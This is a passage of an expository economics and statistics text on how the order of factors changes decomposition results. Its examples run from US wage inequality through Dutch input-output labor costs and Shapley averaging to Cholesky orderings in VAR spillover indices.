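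Since 1979 is the baseline, this route runs backwards, and the factor that moves first, here the minimum wage, gets its last-in effect.

The table gives the results for men, with each factor's share as a percentage of the total change. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1.

| Measure of inequality | Total change | Minimum wage | Unions | Other attributes | Supply and demand | Residual |
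|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log wages | 0.072 | 24.8 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| Gap from 10th percentile to median | 0.076 | 65.7 | −25.6 | 49.7 | 10.9 | −0.7 |
| Gap from median to 90th percentile | 0.119 | −0.4 | 33.7 | 2.3 | 27.0 | 37.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.041 | 11.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 33.0 |

The minimum wage is the most important of the four factors when inequality is measured by the standard deviation, but only the third when it is measured by the Gini coefficient, which gives more weight to the middle of the distribution. The minimum wage explains two thirds of the widening gap in the lower half and none of it in the upper half. The decline in unions narrowed the gap in the lower half because it pulled down wages near the median. All of these figures come from the same order of decomposition, so the choice of measure alone can change the ranking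 of the factors.

The results also depend on where the wage distribution is cut. The minimum wage in 1979 was $2.90, but DiNardo and colleagues made the cut at $3.00 because an abnormally large number of workers reported earning exactly that. These workers may have misreported their wages, or the minimum may have slightly raised wages just above it. With the cut at $2.90, the minimum wage explains only 9.7% of the increase in the standard deviation for men, down from 24.8%. Leaving out part-time workers, as many earlier studies of men did, also reduces the estimated effect of the minimum wage on men's standard deviation, from 0.018 to 0.013.

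### The reverse order

DiNardo and colleagues worried that putting the minimum wage and unions first might exaggerate their importance. So they repeated the decomposition in reverse, restoring supply and demand first, then the other attributes, then unionization and finally the minimum wage.

The share attributed to supply and demand rises, and the share attributed to the minimum wage falls. Unions now explain 21% of the increase in men's standard deviation, compared with 14.3% before. Unions and the minimum wage together explain about 38%, compared with 39.1% before, so the minimum wage alone explains roughly 17%.

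The minimum wage's share is smaller in the reverse order because demand for less skilled workers fell during the 1980s, which pushed more of them down to wages where the minimum matters. For example, a worker might have earned $2.80 an hour in 1988, in 1979 dollars, but $3.08 if supply and demand had not changed. In the first order, this worker's wage is below the 1979 minimum when it is restored, so the decomposition attributes the resulting change to the minimum wage. In the reverse order, the correction for supply and demand has already raised the wage above the 1979 minimum, so restoring the minimum has no effect. The two changes interact, because the fall in the minimum wage increased inequality more than it would have if demand had not also fallen.

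Both figures for the minimum wage can be right, because they measure different effects. The 24.8% is the effect of the minimum wage's decline given the workforce, unions, and supply and demand of 1988. The figure of about 17% is the effect the decline would have had if those three factors had stayed as they were in 1979.

DiNardo and colleagues conclude that reversing the order does not affect their qualitative results. This is true of the minimum wage and unions taken together, but not of their ranking. For men, the minimum wage matters more than unions in the first order and less in the second.

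### Why the residual stays the same

In both orders, the residual is 24.4% of the increase, because both end with the same imaginary distribution. In that distribution, all four factors have their 1979 values and workers are otherwise paid as in 1988. The residual is the difference between it and the actual distribution for 1979.

This is only guaranteed if the estimated weights agree, and separately fitted models could easily break the agreement. The first order uses a weight for unionization given the other attributes and a weight for the attributes themselves. The reverse order needs a weight *ψ_u* for unionization alone and a weight for the attributes given union status. Instead of fitting another model for the last of these, DiNardo and colleagues compute it from the others:

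$$\psi_{x|u}=\frac{\psi_{u|x}\,\psi_x}{\psi_u}.$$

The product of the two weights is then the same in both orders by construction.

But the residual is independent of the order only because it always comes last. If an analyst began by replacing the 1988 pay structure with the 1979 one, and then changed the four factors, the residual would generally be different. Choosing whether to change the pay structure first or last is the same choice as the one between men's and women's returns in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

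### A stable total with an unstable split

Swapping the two institutions cannot change their combined share as long as they stay next to each other in the order. Moving the pair from the front to the back can change it, but only by the sum of the interactions that involve at least one institution and at least one of the other two factors. For men, the combined share changes by only about one percentage point, so that sum is small.

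The split between the minimum wage and unions changes by about seven points, which two mechanisms could explain. The two may interact with each other, so that reversing their order moves the interaction from one to the other without changing their combined share. Or each may interact with supply and demand or with the other attributes, in opposite directions that cancel in the total. The explanation about less skilled workers is of the second kind, but DiNardo and colleagues offer no matching explanation for the larger share of unions. Two orders are not enough to distinguish these mechanisms. Four factors have 24 possible orders, and some of the other 22 place supply and demand between the minimum wage and unions, which could change their combined share.

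Still, the claim about the institutions as a group is much better supported than the claims about each one. The residual is the same in both orders, so the four factors always explain 75.6% of the increase, and in the reverse order institutions account for about 38 points of this. Supply and demand could match that figure only if the other attributes explained nothing. The conclusion that institutions were as important as supply and demand therefore seems to hold for men in both orders.

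Missing data can also prevent a total from being split correctly, even when the total itself is right. If abler people get more schooling and no survey records ability, nobody can say how much of a wage difference comes from schooling and how much from ability. Fortin and colleagues show that the division between characteristics and pay structure can still be valid, provided that ability and schooling are related in the same way in both groups or years.

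### Remedies

Fortin and colleagues describe how to give each covariate a share that doesn't depend on the order. The analyst reweights one year's workers to match the other year's on every covariate, then repeats the reweighting with one covariate left out. The difference between the two results is that covariate's share. This is its last-in effect, with all the others as controls.

Fortin and colleagues present this method as in the spirit of Gelbach's, but unlike his shares, these don't add up to the total, and neither do the last-in effects of layers A and B. The remainder is an interaction that they say is hard to interpret. They recommend the method mainly for researchers interested in one particular factor. The 24.8% for the minimum wage is already a figure of this kind.

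A second remedy produces shares that are independent of the order and also add up. An influence function gives, for each worker, the rate at which a statistic changes as workers with that wage become slightly more common. Adding the statistic itself gives the recentered influence function, or RIF, whose average over all workers is exactly the statistic. For the variance, the RIF is the squared distance of a worker's wage from the mean. For a quantile *Q_τ*, the wage that a proportion *τ* of workers do not exceed, it is

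$$\mathrm{RIF}(y;Q_\tau)=Q_\tau+\frac{\tau-\mathbf{1}\{y\le Q_\tau\}}{f(Q_\tau)}.$$

Here **1**{*y* ≤ *Q_τ*} is 1 for workers whose wages are at or below the quantile and 0 for the rest, and *f* is the density of wages at the quantile.

The analyst replaces each worker's wage with this number, runs an ordinary linear regression on the covariates and then applies the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. As with a mean, the order of the covariates doesn't affect the result, and their shares sum to the explained part. The analyst must still choose which year's coefficients to use.

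However, the method treats a curved function as a straight line. Suppose that half of all workers have a log wage of 2 and half have a log wage of 3. Everyone is 0.5 away from the mean, so the RIF for the variance is 0.25 for both groups, and the regression implies that changing the mix of workers has no effect on inequality. If the better-paid group grows from 50% to 60%, the true variance is 0.24, so the estimate of 0.25 is close. If the group grows to 90%, the true variance is 0.09, and the estimate is far too high. Interactions among the covariates are part of the curvature, so the method leaves them out and does not have to divide them among the covariates.

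For quantiles, the approximation also depends on a good estimate of the density, which is hard to get when many workers earn the same round figure or exactly the minimum wage. Fortin and colleagues suggest starting with RIF regressions, because they are easy to run, and then checking the results by reweighting. Neither this remedy nor the previous one is designed for the federal minimum wage, the main factor in the 1996 study. It is the same for every worker in a given year, so a regression across workers in that year cannot estimate a coefficient for it.

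The remaining option is to keep one order and defend it. Fortin and colleagues give the example of a study of young Americans that accounts for gender and race first, and for test scores and education afterwards. Gender and race are fixed before anyone takes a test and can influence education, but not the reverse, so it makes sense to include them without controlling for what comes later. In this case the order reflects the direction of influence between the factors, which gives the resulting shares a clear interpretation.

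The four factors behind the rise in wage inequality have no such obvious sequence. Autor points out that unions and the minimum wage could be independent forces or could result from markets and politics. He treats them as independent for convenience and calls this "quite imperfect". DiNardo and colleagues don't claim that their first order follows the order of causes. They also report the reverse order, which was probably the most honest option they had.

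### Accounting and causation

Fortin and colleagues warn that decompositions measure contributions in an accounting sense and generally do not support causal conclusions. A large share for some factor is a reason to study that factor, but it doesn't show how the factor affects wages. Getting similar results from both orders doesn't solve this problem, because both can depend on the same mistaken assumption.

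Lewis's objection about unions applies to both orders in the 1996 study, because both keep the union and nonunion wages of 1988 while restoring the union membership of 1979. DiNardo and colleagues say it is "a misuse of language" to describe a reweighted distribution simply as the one that would have prevailed. Stronger unions might have raised pay at nonunion firms that wanted to keep unions out. The error could also run the other way, because workers who join unions may differ from those who don't in ways the survey doesn't measure. On balance, DiNardo and colleagues think they probably overstate the effect of unions.

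Later work suggests that the effects on other workers are large. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, which covers 1979 to 2017, Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021) estimate that the threat of unionization doubles the contribution of union decline to the rise in inequality among men. When they allow the minimum wage to affect wages above it, the decline in the minimum wage explains two thirds of the increase in inequality in the lower part of the women's wage distribution. These corrections are larger than the shift that DiNardo and colleagues found when they reversed the order.

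The best evidence in the 1996 study that the minimum wage and unions affect inequality comes from 1973 to 1979, when the real minimum wage rose and union membership increased slightly. If these institutions reduce inequality, they should have pushed it down in those years. Wage inequality among men did fall, and DiNardo and colleagues attribute 35% of the decline to the minimum wage and 26% to unions. These percentages depend on the same assumptions as those for the 1980s, but inequality could have risen instead, which would have been evidence against a causal effect.

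## Dutch input-output accounts: 24 orders and their average

DiNardo and colleagues ran their four-factor decomposition in two of the 24 possible orders. Two years later, Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), economists at the University of Groningen, ran a different four-factor decomposition in all 24. In *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, they studied the growth of labor costs in Dutch industries between 1986 and 1992. Other researchers knew that such decompositions were not unique, but had largely neglected how much this mattered. The Dutch results show how much the shares can change with the order, and whether averaging over the orders is a good way to get a single answer.

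### Labor costs as a product

Structural decomposition applies when an outcome is a product of several factors, often matrices, and an analyst wants to split its change over time among them. The data usually come from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry. De Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, reworks the Dutch example and writes the model as

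$$w=\hat u\,L\,B\,f.$$

Here *w* lists the labor costs of 214 industries, and *û* contains the labor cost per guilder of each industry's output. The vector *f* gives total spending in five categories of final demand, such as private consumption and exports. The matrix *B* gives the demand mix, which is how the spending in each category divides among the industries' products.

The remaining factor, *L*, is the Leontief inverse, which economists use to count indirect as well as direct requirements. Let *A* be the matrix whose entries give the input from one industry that another needs per guilder of its output. Then

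$$L=(I-A)^{-1}=I+A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

The identity matrix *I* stands for the product the final buyer gets, *A* for the inputs used to make it, *A*² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on. If there were only one industry and it used 0.2 guilders of its own product per guilder of output, it would have to produce 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 guilders' worth to deliver one guilder's worth to buyers. A change in *L* represents a change in technology.

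The problem appears even in a product of two numbers. Suppose *a* rises from 2 to 3 and *b* rises from 4 to 6, so their product rises by 10, from 8 to 18. If *a* changes first, it accounts for (3 − 2) × 4 = 4 of the rise and *b* accounts for 3 × (6 − 4) = 6. If *b* changes first, *a* accounts for 6 and *b* for 4. Averaged over the two orders, each accounts for 5.

In a product of this kind, a factor's effect when it changes last is its effect when it changes first, multiplied by the combined growth ratio of the other factors. Here *b* grows by half, so the effect of *a* is 4 if it changes first and 6 if it changes last. The order should therefore matter most where the other factors have changed a lot.

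### The range over 24 orders

De Boer reproduces the lowest and highest shares that Dietzenbacher and Los found for ten industries, chosen because their labor costs grew most in percentage or absolute terms. The table shows five of these industries, in millions of guilders.

| Industry | Total rise | Labor cost per unit | Technology | Demand mix | Demand level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic advice | 897 (166%) | 8 to 21 | 393 to 517 | 177 to 239 | 143 to 301 |
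| Computer services | 1,597 (128%) | 119 to 248 | 584 to 823 | 209 to 302 | 333 to 599 |
| Wholesale trade | 7,500 (57%) | 1,903 to 2,607 | 388 to 614 | 597 to 912 | 3,606 to 4,428 |
| Retail trade | 4,499 (58%) | 1,236 to 1,686 | 7 to 9 | 245 to 376 | 2,482 to 2,971 |
| Special education | 2,642 (32%) | 1,169 to 1,525 | −8 to −6 | −714 to −506 | 1,723 to 2,117 |

In economic advice, the level of demand explains 16% to 34% of the rise, depending on the order. The order also determines whether the level of demand contributes more than the demand mix. The demand mix contributes at least 177 million when the level of demand contributes 143 million, but at most 239 million when the level of demand contributes 301 million.

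The ranges are narrower in wholesale trade, where costs grew much less in percentage terms. In every order, the level of demand ranks first and labor cost per unit second, because the lowest figure for demand is above the highest figure for labor cost. In retail trade, the whole ranking is the same in all 24 orders. An analyst can report these rankings without choosing an order or averaging.

No factor's share changes sign between orders in any of the ten industries. This is partly arithmetic, because raising one factor in a product of positive numbers always raises the product, whatever the other factors do. The signs for technology and the demand mix are less constrained, because some entries in those matrices rise while others fall. The signs in a machine-learning model may not be constrained at all, and in the *Titanic* example the share of ticket class did change sign.

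### Two opposite orders instead of 24

Before 1998, many researchers averaged only two of the 24 decompositions, one that changes the factors in order from left to right in the formula and one that changes them from right to left. Dietzenbacher and Los found this average remarkably close to the average of all 24.

Interactions between factors may explain this. Reversing an order moves each two-way interaction from one factor to the other, so averaging an order with its reverse splits every two-way interaction in half, as the full average does. The two averages can differ only in how they divide interactions among three or more factors.

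If three factors each rise from 10 to 11, their product rises by 331. Each factor adds 100 alone, each pair adds an interaction of 10, and the three-way interaction is 1. A factor's contribution is 100 if it changes first and 121 if it changes last. Averaging one order with its reverse gives 110.5 for the first and last factors and 110 for the middle one. Averaging all six orders gives 110.33 for each.

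Averaging an order with its reverse works here because the changes are small. If three factors instead go from 0 to 1, the change in their product comes entirely from their three-way interaction. Averaging an order with its reverse then gives half the credit to each of the first and last factors and none to the middle one, while averaging all the orders gives each factor a third. Turning on a network's layer is often closer to this case, so using only two opposite orders is probably riskier for layers than it was for Dutch labor costs.

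Four factors also give 12 pairs of opposite orders. Muradov (2021), in *Structural decomposition analysis with disaggregate factors within the Leontief inverse*, repeats de Haan's objection that there is no reason to prefer one pair over another. Muradov instead averages each factor's first-in and last-in effects, which don't depend on how the other factors are arranged. The shares then don't add up exactly. In the example, each of the three factors gets 110.5, for a total of 331.5 instead of 331.

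Muradov needed a shortcut because he was splitting the technology factor, one industry or group of industries at a time. Changes inside a Leontief inverse interact even though the entries of *A* are only added together. Suppose an industry starts using its own product as both fuel and raw material, and each use takes 0.25 guilders per guilder of output. The output needed to deliver one guilder's worth rises from 1 to 1.33 with the first use and to 2 with both, so whichever use is counted second gets twice the credit. In tests on Danish and Dutch tables with five to eight factors inside the inverse, averaging each factor's effect when changed first and when changed last approximated the average over all orders better than three other shortcuts.

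Another popular method multiplies each factor's change by the midpoints of the others. For the three factors that rise from 10 to 11, this gives 1 × 10.5 × 10.5 = 110.25 each, or 330.75 in total, which is 0.25 less than the actual change of 331. Midpoint weights were almost exact for the Dutch data too, but Dietzenbacher and Los write that this method "only conceals the problem". The example supports them, because the error comes from the three-way interaction alone and doesn't show that each share can be anything from 100 to 121, depending on the order.

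### Reasons to average

Averaging over orders is older than the Shapley value. *Decomposition analysis* (De Boer and Rodrigues, 2019) traces it to price statistics, where a rise in spending is split into the effects of prices and quantities. In 1871 Laspeyres valued a basket of goods from the earlier period at old and new prices, which is equivalent to switching prices first. In 1874 Paasche used the later period's basket, which is equivalent to switching them last. Bennet averaged the two effects in 1920. In 1945, eight years before Shapley's paper, Siegel extended the equivalent average for ratios to any number of factors.

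Price statisticians also test whether swapping the two dates reverses the signs of the shares and changes nothing else. The average passes this test, but a single order fails it. If *a* moves first, its share is (3 − 2) × 4 = 4 going forwards but (2 − 3) × 6 = −6 going backwards. Averaged over both orders, its share is 5 going forwards and −5 going backwards.

Shorrocks justified the average with Shapley's requirements, treating each set of starting and final values as a separate game. Christiansen objects that this ignores the rest of the function, and derives the same average from nine requirements on how a rule must treat whole functions. For example, a factor that never affects the outcome must not affect the other factors' shares, and a continuous outcome must have continuous shares. Converting a factor to another scale must not change any share, provided the baseline stays at zero.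 Christiansen describes the nine requirements as hidden assumptions that people accept whenever they average over orders, but someone who rejects one of them need not accept the average.

When there are too many factors to average over every order, analysts can sample orders at random. Fairlie (2017), in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition*, does this for group differences in yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person is self-employed. Nearly a thousand studies had used Fairlie's original method, which switches characteristics in sequence. The order matters because these studies fit an S-shaped curve, usually a logit, that turns a sum of characteristics into a probability. If two characteristics each add 1 to the sum, they raise the probability from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, so whichever is switched first gets 23 points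 and the other gets 15. Fairlie puts the characteristics in a new random order in each round of a simulation and averages the results.

Banks have the same problem when they compare two forecasts of their credit losses. The loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models and the managers' adjustments may all have changed from one year's run to the next. Analysts usually replace one input at a time, which they call a walk. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, compare the alternatives by what they require and how much computation they take, but don't test them on actual forecasts. With five blocks of inputs, exact Shapley values take 30 runs beyond the two the bank already has. For longer lists, Mei and Lin describe the same random sampling of orders. The shares from each sampled order add up to the total change, so their averages do too,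 even if the individual shares are still uncertain. They recommend the same shortcut as in the Dutch study, pairing each sampled order with its reverse, to reduce that uncertainty.

### An average of different situations

The main argument against averaging is that the result may not describe any situation of interest. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, gives an extreme example from East Germany after reunification in 1990. Unemployment rose drastically, and so did the income gap between people with and without jobs. Adding the higher unemployment to the nearly socialist incomes of 1990 has almost no effect on the income distribution, because people without jobs were not much poorer, but adding it to the incomes of a few years later has a very large effect.

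The Shapley value for unemployment is halfway between the two, but "almost none in the old economy and a great deal in the new one" is much more useful for understanding what happened in East Germany and requires reporting only one more number.

The equal split of the interaction also remains a convention. De Boer and Rodrigues quote one energy economist's principle for it, "jointly created and equally distributed". Audoly and colleagues, who favor the Shapley value, work through a case in which a variable that has no effect unless another is present still receives half of their joint effect.

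### Merging and splitting factors

A factor's Shapley value can also change when nothing about the factor has changed. In the example with *a* and *b*, suppose *b* is the product of two factors, *c* and *d*. While *b* rises from 4 to 6, *c* rises from 1 to 6 and *d* falls from 4 to 1.

| Factors and orders | *a* | *b* in total | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b*, both orders | 5 | 5 | | |
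| *a*, *c* and *d*, all six orders | 7.5 | 2.5 | 30 | −27.5 |
| *a*, *c* and *d*, four orders that keep *c* and *d* together | 5 | 5 | 31.25 | −26.25 |

Splitting *b* raises the share of *a* from half of the total to three quarters. In one of the six orders, *a* changes after *c* but before *d*. At that point *cd* is 24, compared with 4 at the start and 6 at the end, so the contribution attributed to *a* in that order is the change in *a* multiplied by 24.

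Grouping factors differently can change their shares, a weakness that Biewen notes Shorrocks was aware of. Audoly and colleagues give the usual advice to group factors judiciously to save computation, but the choice of grouping can affect the results. Neural networks have the same problem, because a researcher can treat a layer as one factor or as a dozen attention heads and an MLP, and that choice can change the shares of the other layers.

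The last row of the table uses the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep the members of a group next to each other. It gives *a* the same 5 as before the split, and usually takes less computation. For nine inputs in three groups of three, Mei and Lin's formula gives at most 78 extra runs, compared with 510 for ordinary Shapley values. They stress that the Owen value is a different rule for dividing credit, not a faster way to compute Shapley values. The analyst must justify the groups and should choose them before seeing the results.

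### Reporting the interactions

Biewen proposes listing the effect of each factor alone and every interaction separately, which extends the three-fold wage decomposition to any number of factors. In the example, *a* and *b* each contribute 4 and their interaction is 2. If the analyst splits *b* into *c* and *d*, the effect of *a* is still 4, and the three interactions that involve *a* are 20, −3 and −15, which again sum to 2.

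Unlike the Shapley values, this list is enough to work out the shares for every order. Biewen argues that the Shapley value can hide the most interesting part of the result, but doesn't claim that it is wrong.

Rothe (2012), in *Decomposing the Composition Effect*, independently developed a similar scheme for differences between groups of people. The scheme has a separate term for differences in how people's characteristics occur together, so it does not combine correlation and interaction in one number.

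The drawback of this approach is the number of terms. Four factors have 15, which a reader can manage, but twelve layers would have 4,095. The effects also depend on the baseline. The effects of *a* and *b* are −6 each and the interaction is 2 when measured backwards from the final state. Reporting the interactions seems clearly better than reporting only an average when there are a few factors. With many factors, the lowest and highest shares, as in the Dutch table, are a reasonable compromise.

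### Dividing by growth rates

De Boer prefers a method that never switches the factors one at a time. The Montgomery decomposition, from 1929, uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If *v* is the product, the share of *a* is

$$\frac{v_1-v_0}{\ln(v_1/v_0)}\,\ln\frac{a_1}{a_0},$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and the end. The fraction is the logarithmic mean of *v₀* and *v₁*, which always lies between them. Each factor thus gets credit in proportion to its growth on a logarithmic scale. If the outcome is a sum of products, as in the Dutch model, the analyst applies the formula to every product and adds up the results.

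In the example, *a* and *b* both grow by half, so each gets 5, the same as the average over orders. If *b* tripled to 12 instead, *a* and *b* would get 7.5 and 20.5, while the average over orders would give them 8 and 20. Splitting *b* into *c* and *d* doesn't change *a*'s share, because the formula for *a* contains only *a* and the whole product.

The method needs only one calculation, and for most of the Dutch industries its results were similar to the average over 24 orders. In the economic advice industry, every share was within 7 million guilders of that average. But the method requires values to keep the same sign from start to end, and de Boer and Rodrigues advise against it when the sign changes. It also works only for products of factors. Muradov could not use it for factors inside a Leontief inverse, and it has no obvious counterpart for a neural network, whose output is not a product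 with one factor per layer.

De Boer's calculations also show that other choices can affect the results more than order does. There are several ways to treat the margins of wholesalers and retailers in input-output tables, and de Boer tried two. The contribution of technology to labor costs in wholesale trade was 625 million guilders with one and 244 million with the other. Both figures lie outside the range of 388 to 614 million that the 24 orders produced. In retail trade the contribution was 342 million with one treatment and −9 million with the other. Averaging over orders does not reduce this kind of uncertainty. Jensen's *Sense and sensitivity of structural decomposition analysis* reports similar experience at Statistics Denmark, where choices made before the decomposition can affect the outcome and probably the conclusions.

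### Factors that cannot move separately

Every method that switches factors one at a time assumes that the mixed states along the way are possible, but sometimes they aren't. An industry's value added is what remains of its output after it has paid for its inputs, so if it spends more of each guilder of output on inputs, its value added per guilder must fall. In a later paper on the growth of Dutch value added from 1972 to 1986, Dietzenbacher and Los call factors linked in this way fully dependent and show that they may bias a decomposition. Averaging over more orders doesn't remove the bias, because the average still includes the impossible states.

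Mei and Lin face a practical version of this problem. A bank's new model may need data that the old portfolio file doesn't contain, so the run that combines them fails. They recommend treating such inputs as a single factor. The problem is harder to notice in a neural network, because a researcher who averages over all combinations of layers gets an output for each one without an error message, even for combinations that never occur in normal use.

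## Economic shocks ranked by an assumed causal order

In the Dutch accounts, the analyst can see how much each factor changed. Macroeconomists studying the causes of a recession usually can't, because those causes never appear directly in the data. They call these causes shocks, meaning changes that no one could have predicted from past data, such as an unexpected tightening of monetary policy. Economists infer shocks from the errors of a forecasting model, and the usual method requires them to assume an order in which the variables affect one another.

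The forecasting model is a vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, introduced VARs to macroeconomics with six quarterly series for the United States and West Germany: the money supply, real output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices. Each of the six equations contains the previous four quarters of all six series, so the model has 144 coefficients on past values. They are hard to interpret one by one, so Sims traced how all six series respond to a typical forecast error in one of them.

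The forecast errors are correlated. If output and prices both come out higher than expected in the same quarter, the output error may have caused the price error, or the reverse, or something else may have caused both. Sims therefore converted the errors into uncorrelated shocks, and remarked that there is "no unique best way to do this". He put the series in the order listed above, so a money shock can affect all six series within the same quarter, while an import-price shock affects only import prices at first. From the next quarter on, any shock can affect any series. Economists call this a Cholesky ordering, after the matrix factorization used to compute the shocks.

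With this order, money shocks are the main source of long-run variation in American wages, prices and import prices. Money comes first, so every movement it shares with the other series within a quarter is attributed to it. The order can't fully explain the result, though, because Sims used the same order for West Germany and got a different result.

### Two errors, two orders

Suppose a VAR has two variables whose one-step forecast errors, *u₁* and *u₂*, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. If variable 1 comes first, the errors are

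$$u_1=e_1,\qquad u_2=0.5\,e_1+\sqrt{0.75}\,e_2,$$

where *e₁* and *e₂* are uncorrelated shocks with variance 1. The variance of *u₂* is 0.25 + 0.75, so shock 1 explains 25% of it. If variable 2 comes first, the errors are

$$u_2=e_2,\qquad u_1=0.5\,e_2+\sqrt{0.75}\,e_1.$$

Now shock 1 explains none of the variance of variable 2, and shock 2 explains 25% of the variance of variable 1.

Everything here is linear, so the order matters because of correlation, not interaction. A longer sample wouldn't help choose between the two versions, because both imply exactly the same correlation of 0.5. It would only give a more precise estimate of that correlation. Choosing between the versions requires information beyond the variances and correlations.

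### Information from outside the data

Sometimes theory or timing provides that information. Kilian, Plante and Richter (2022), in *Macroeconomic Responses to Uncertainty Shocks*, accept that some orders are well justified, but say that a complete order rarely is. One of their examples is a model of the world oil market, which relies partly on separate evidence about how much producers change their output within a month when the price changes.

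More often, a researcher can defend only part of an order. Studies of monetary policy commonly put the central bank's interest rate last, assuming that the bank reacts at once to the other variables and that they respond to the bank only later. The estimated effects of a policy shock then don't depend on how the other variables are ordered, but the researcher has to disregard the estimated effects of all the other shocks. The wage studies that account for gender and race before test scores use similar reasoning.

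Other restrictions don't involve an order. Sims gives the textbook example of a farm product. Weather affects the supply of grain but has little effect on the demand for it, so changes in the weather help to separate the two. He doubted that economists could find enough restrictions of this kind for large models, partly because people look ahead. American coffee drinkers who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up before the price rises, so the weather can affect demand as well.

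A more recent approach uses what economists know about particular events. *Shock-percentile Restrictions for SVARs* (2026), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a restriction that Ludvigson, Ma and Ng proposed. It excludes any solution in which the shock to financial uncertainty in October 1987, the month of the Black Monday stock market crash, was below a certain size. More than one solution usually remains. According to the paper, the main challenge is to find restrictions that are both credible and informative enough to support useful conclusions.

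### Trying many orders

A researcher without such information can try several orders and see whether the answer changes. Diebold and Yilmaz (2008) did this in *Measuring Financial Asset Return and Volatility Spillovers* for their spillover index, which measures how strongly the world's stock markets influence one another. The index is the percentage of all forecast error variance that comes from shocks to other variables. In the two-variable example, the total variance is 2, of which 0.25 comes from shocks to the other variable, so the index is 12.5%.

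Diebold and Yilmaz applied their spillover index to 19 national stock markets from 1992 to 2007, forecasting ten weeks ahead. The index was 36% for returns and 40% for volatility. Nineteen markets can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways, too many to try them all. For volatility, they tried 18 orders that moved countries from the front of the list to the back, and another 50 drawn at random. They described the resulting range as small.

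Klößner and Wagner (2014), in *Exploring All VAR Orderings for Calculating Spillovers?*, then found a fast way to compute the exact minimum and maximum over all the orders. It uses the same shortcut as the computation of exact Shapley values, which leaves only 524,288 sets of markets to consider. The true range can be up to three times as large as Diebold and Yilmaz had estimated. A random sample of orders is a good way to estimate an average, as in the nonlinear wage decompositions, but 50 draws out of 10¹⁷ will probably miss the extremes.

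Even when the index varies little across orders, the direction of influence between variables can change a lot. In the two-variable example, the index is 12.5% in both orders, but the direction of influence is completely reversed. Diebold and Yilmaz report that shocks to the American market account for 22.2% of the forecast error variance of Mexican returns, with the United States first in the order. They checked how other orders affect the total index, but not how they affect individual figures like this one.

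*Principled Identification of Structural Dynamic Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model of US output, prices, interest rates and money. The average correlation between each forecast error and the shock named after it stays between 97.45% and 97.50% in every Cholesky ordering, but the correlations for individual pairs vary substantially.

Kilian and colleagues have a more fundamental objection, which applies however many orders one tries. Many studies of economic uncertainty put uncertainty first to get an upper bound on its effect and last to get a lower bound, or treat agreement between the two as a sign that the result is reliable. Kilian and colleagues show with a small counterexample that neither practice is valid. Suppose that growth and uncertainty affect each other within the same month:

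$$u_{\text{growth}}=e_1+0.5\,e_2,\qquad u_{\text{uncertainty}}=-0.5\,e_1+e_2.$$

Here *e₂* is the uncertainty shock, and its true immediate effect on growth is 0.5. The two influences cancel, so the two forecast errors are uncorrelated and both orders give an effect of zero. A researcher who compared the orders would find that they agree, although both are wrong. If the −0.5 becomes −0.9, the two orders give 0 and about −0.30, so the true value lies outside their range and has the opposite sign from the nonzero estimate.

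A Cholesky ordering never allows two variables to affect each other within the same period. If they do, every order is wrong, and so are the results from all of them. The exact limits that Klößner and Wagner compute therefore show how much the index depends on the order, but they are not limits on the true amount of spillover. The Dutch ranges don't have this problem, because the 24 orders there don't represent assumptions about what causes what.

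### Doing without an order

Pesaran and Shin, in *Generalised Impulse Response Analysis in Linear Multivariate Models*, avoid choosing an order by leaving the errors correlated. Their generalized response to an error in one variable is the change in the forecast after seeing that error, taking into account the errors in other variables that usually come with it. In the example, an error of 1 in variable 1 comes with an expected error of 0.5 in variable 2, and vice versa. For one-step forecasts, the share of variable *i*'s variance attributed to shock *j* is the squared correlation of the two errors.

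Each variable is in effect treated as if it came first, so every shock gets its first-in effect. The shares then add up to more than 100 percent, because the part that two errors have in common is counted twice. *Clustered Network Connectedness* (Buchwalter, Diebold and Yilmaz, 2025) gives the usual correction, which is to divide each share by the sum of the shares for that variable. The table compares the methods for the two-variable example, in percent.

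| Method | Variable 1: from shock 1, shock 2 | Variable 2: from shock 1, shock 2 | Spillover index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 first | 100, 0 | 25, 75 | 12.5 |
| Variable 2 first | 75, 25 | 0, 100 | 12.5 |
| Generalized | 100, 25 | 25, 100 | |
| Generalized, rescaled | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 20 |

The rescaled index is higher than the index from either order. Wiesen, Beaumont and colleagues (2018), in *Are generalized spillover indices overstating connectedness?*, note that this often happens in practice, though they argue that the higher values are not unrealistic. Caloia, Cipollini and Muzzioli (2019), in *How do normalization schemes affect net spillovers?*, find that net spillovers (what a market sends to others minus what it receives) also depend on the method of rescaling.

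A larger problem is that the results no longer describe causes. If news about oil prices moves two stock markets at once, the method credits each with moving the other, even if neither did. Buchwalter and colleagues say that generalized responses measure co-movement and not causality. *Generalized Impulse Response Analysis*, a critical note, goes further and argues that the method combines extreme assumptions that contradict each other unless the errors are uncorrelated. In the example, one column of results assumes that variable 1 comes first and the other assumes that variable 2 does, and these assumptions can't both be true.

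How much this matters depends on the purpose. Diebold and Yilmaz switched to generalized responses in 2012. In *On the Past, Present, and Future of the Diebold-Yilmaz Approach* (2022), they explain that they always wanted to describe connections between markets with as few assumptions as possible, without taking a position on the underlying mechanism. The method seems reasonable for that purpose, but it is much less suitable for deciding which market started a crisis.

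Buchwalter and colleagues propose a compromise that orders groups of variables but not the variables within each group. They apply it to the stock markets of 16 countries in three regions. Shocks remain correlated within a region but are uncorrelated between regions, so the method has six possible orders instead of about 21 trillion. It can trace influence from one region to another, but within a region it still measures only co-movement.

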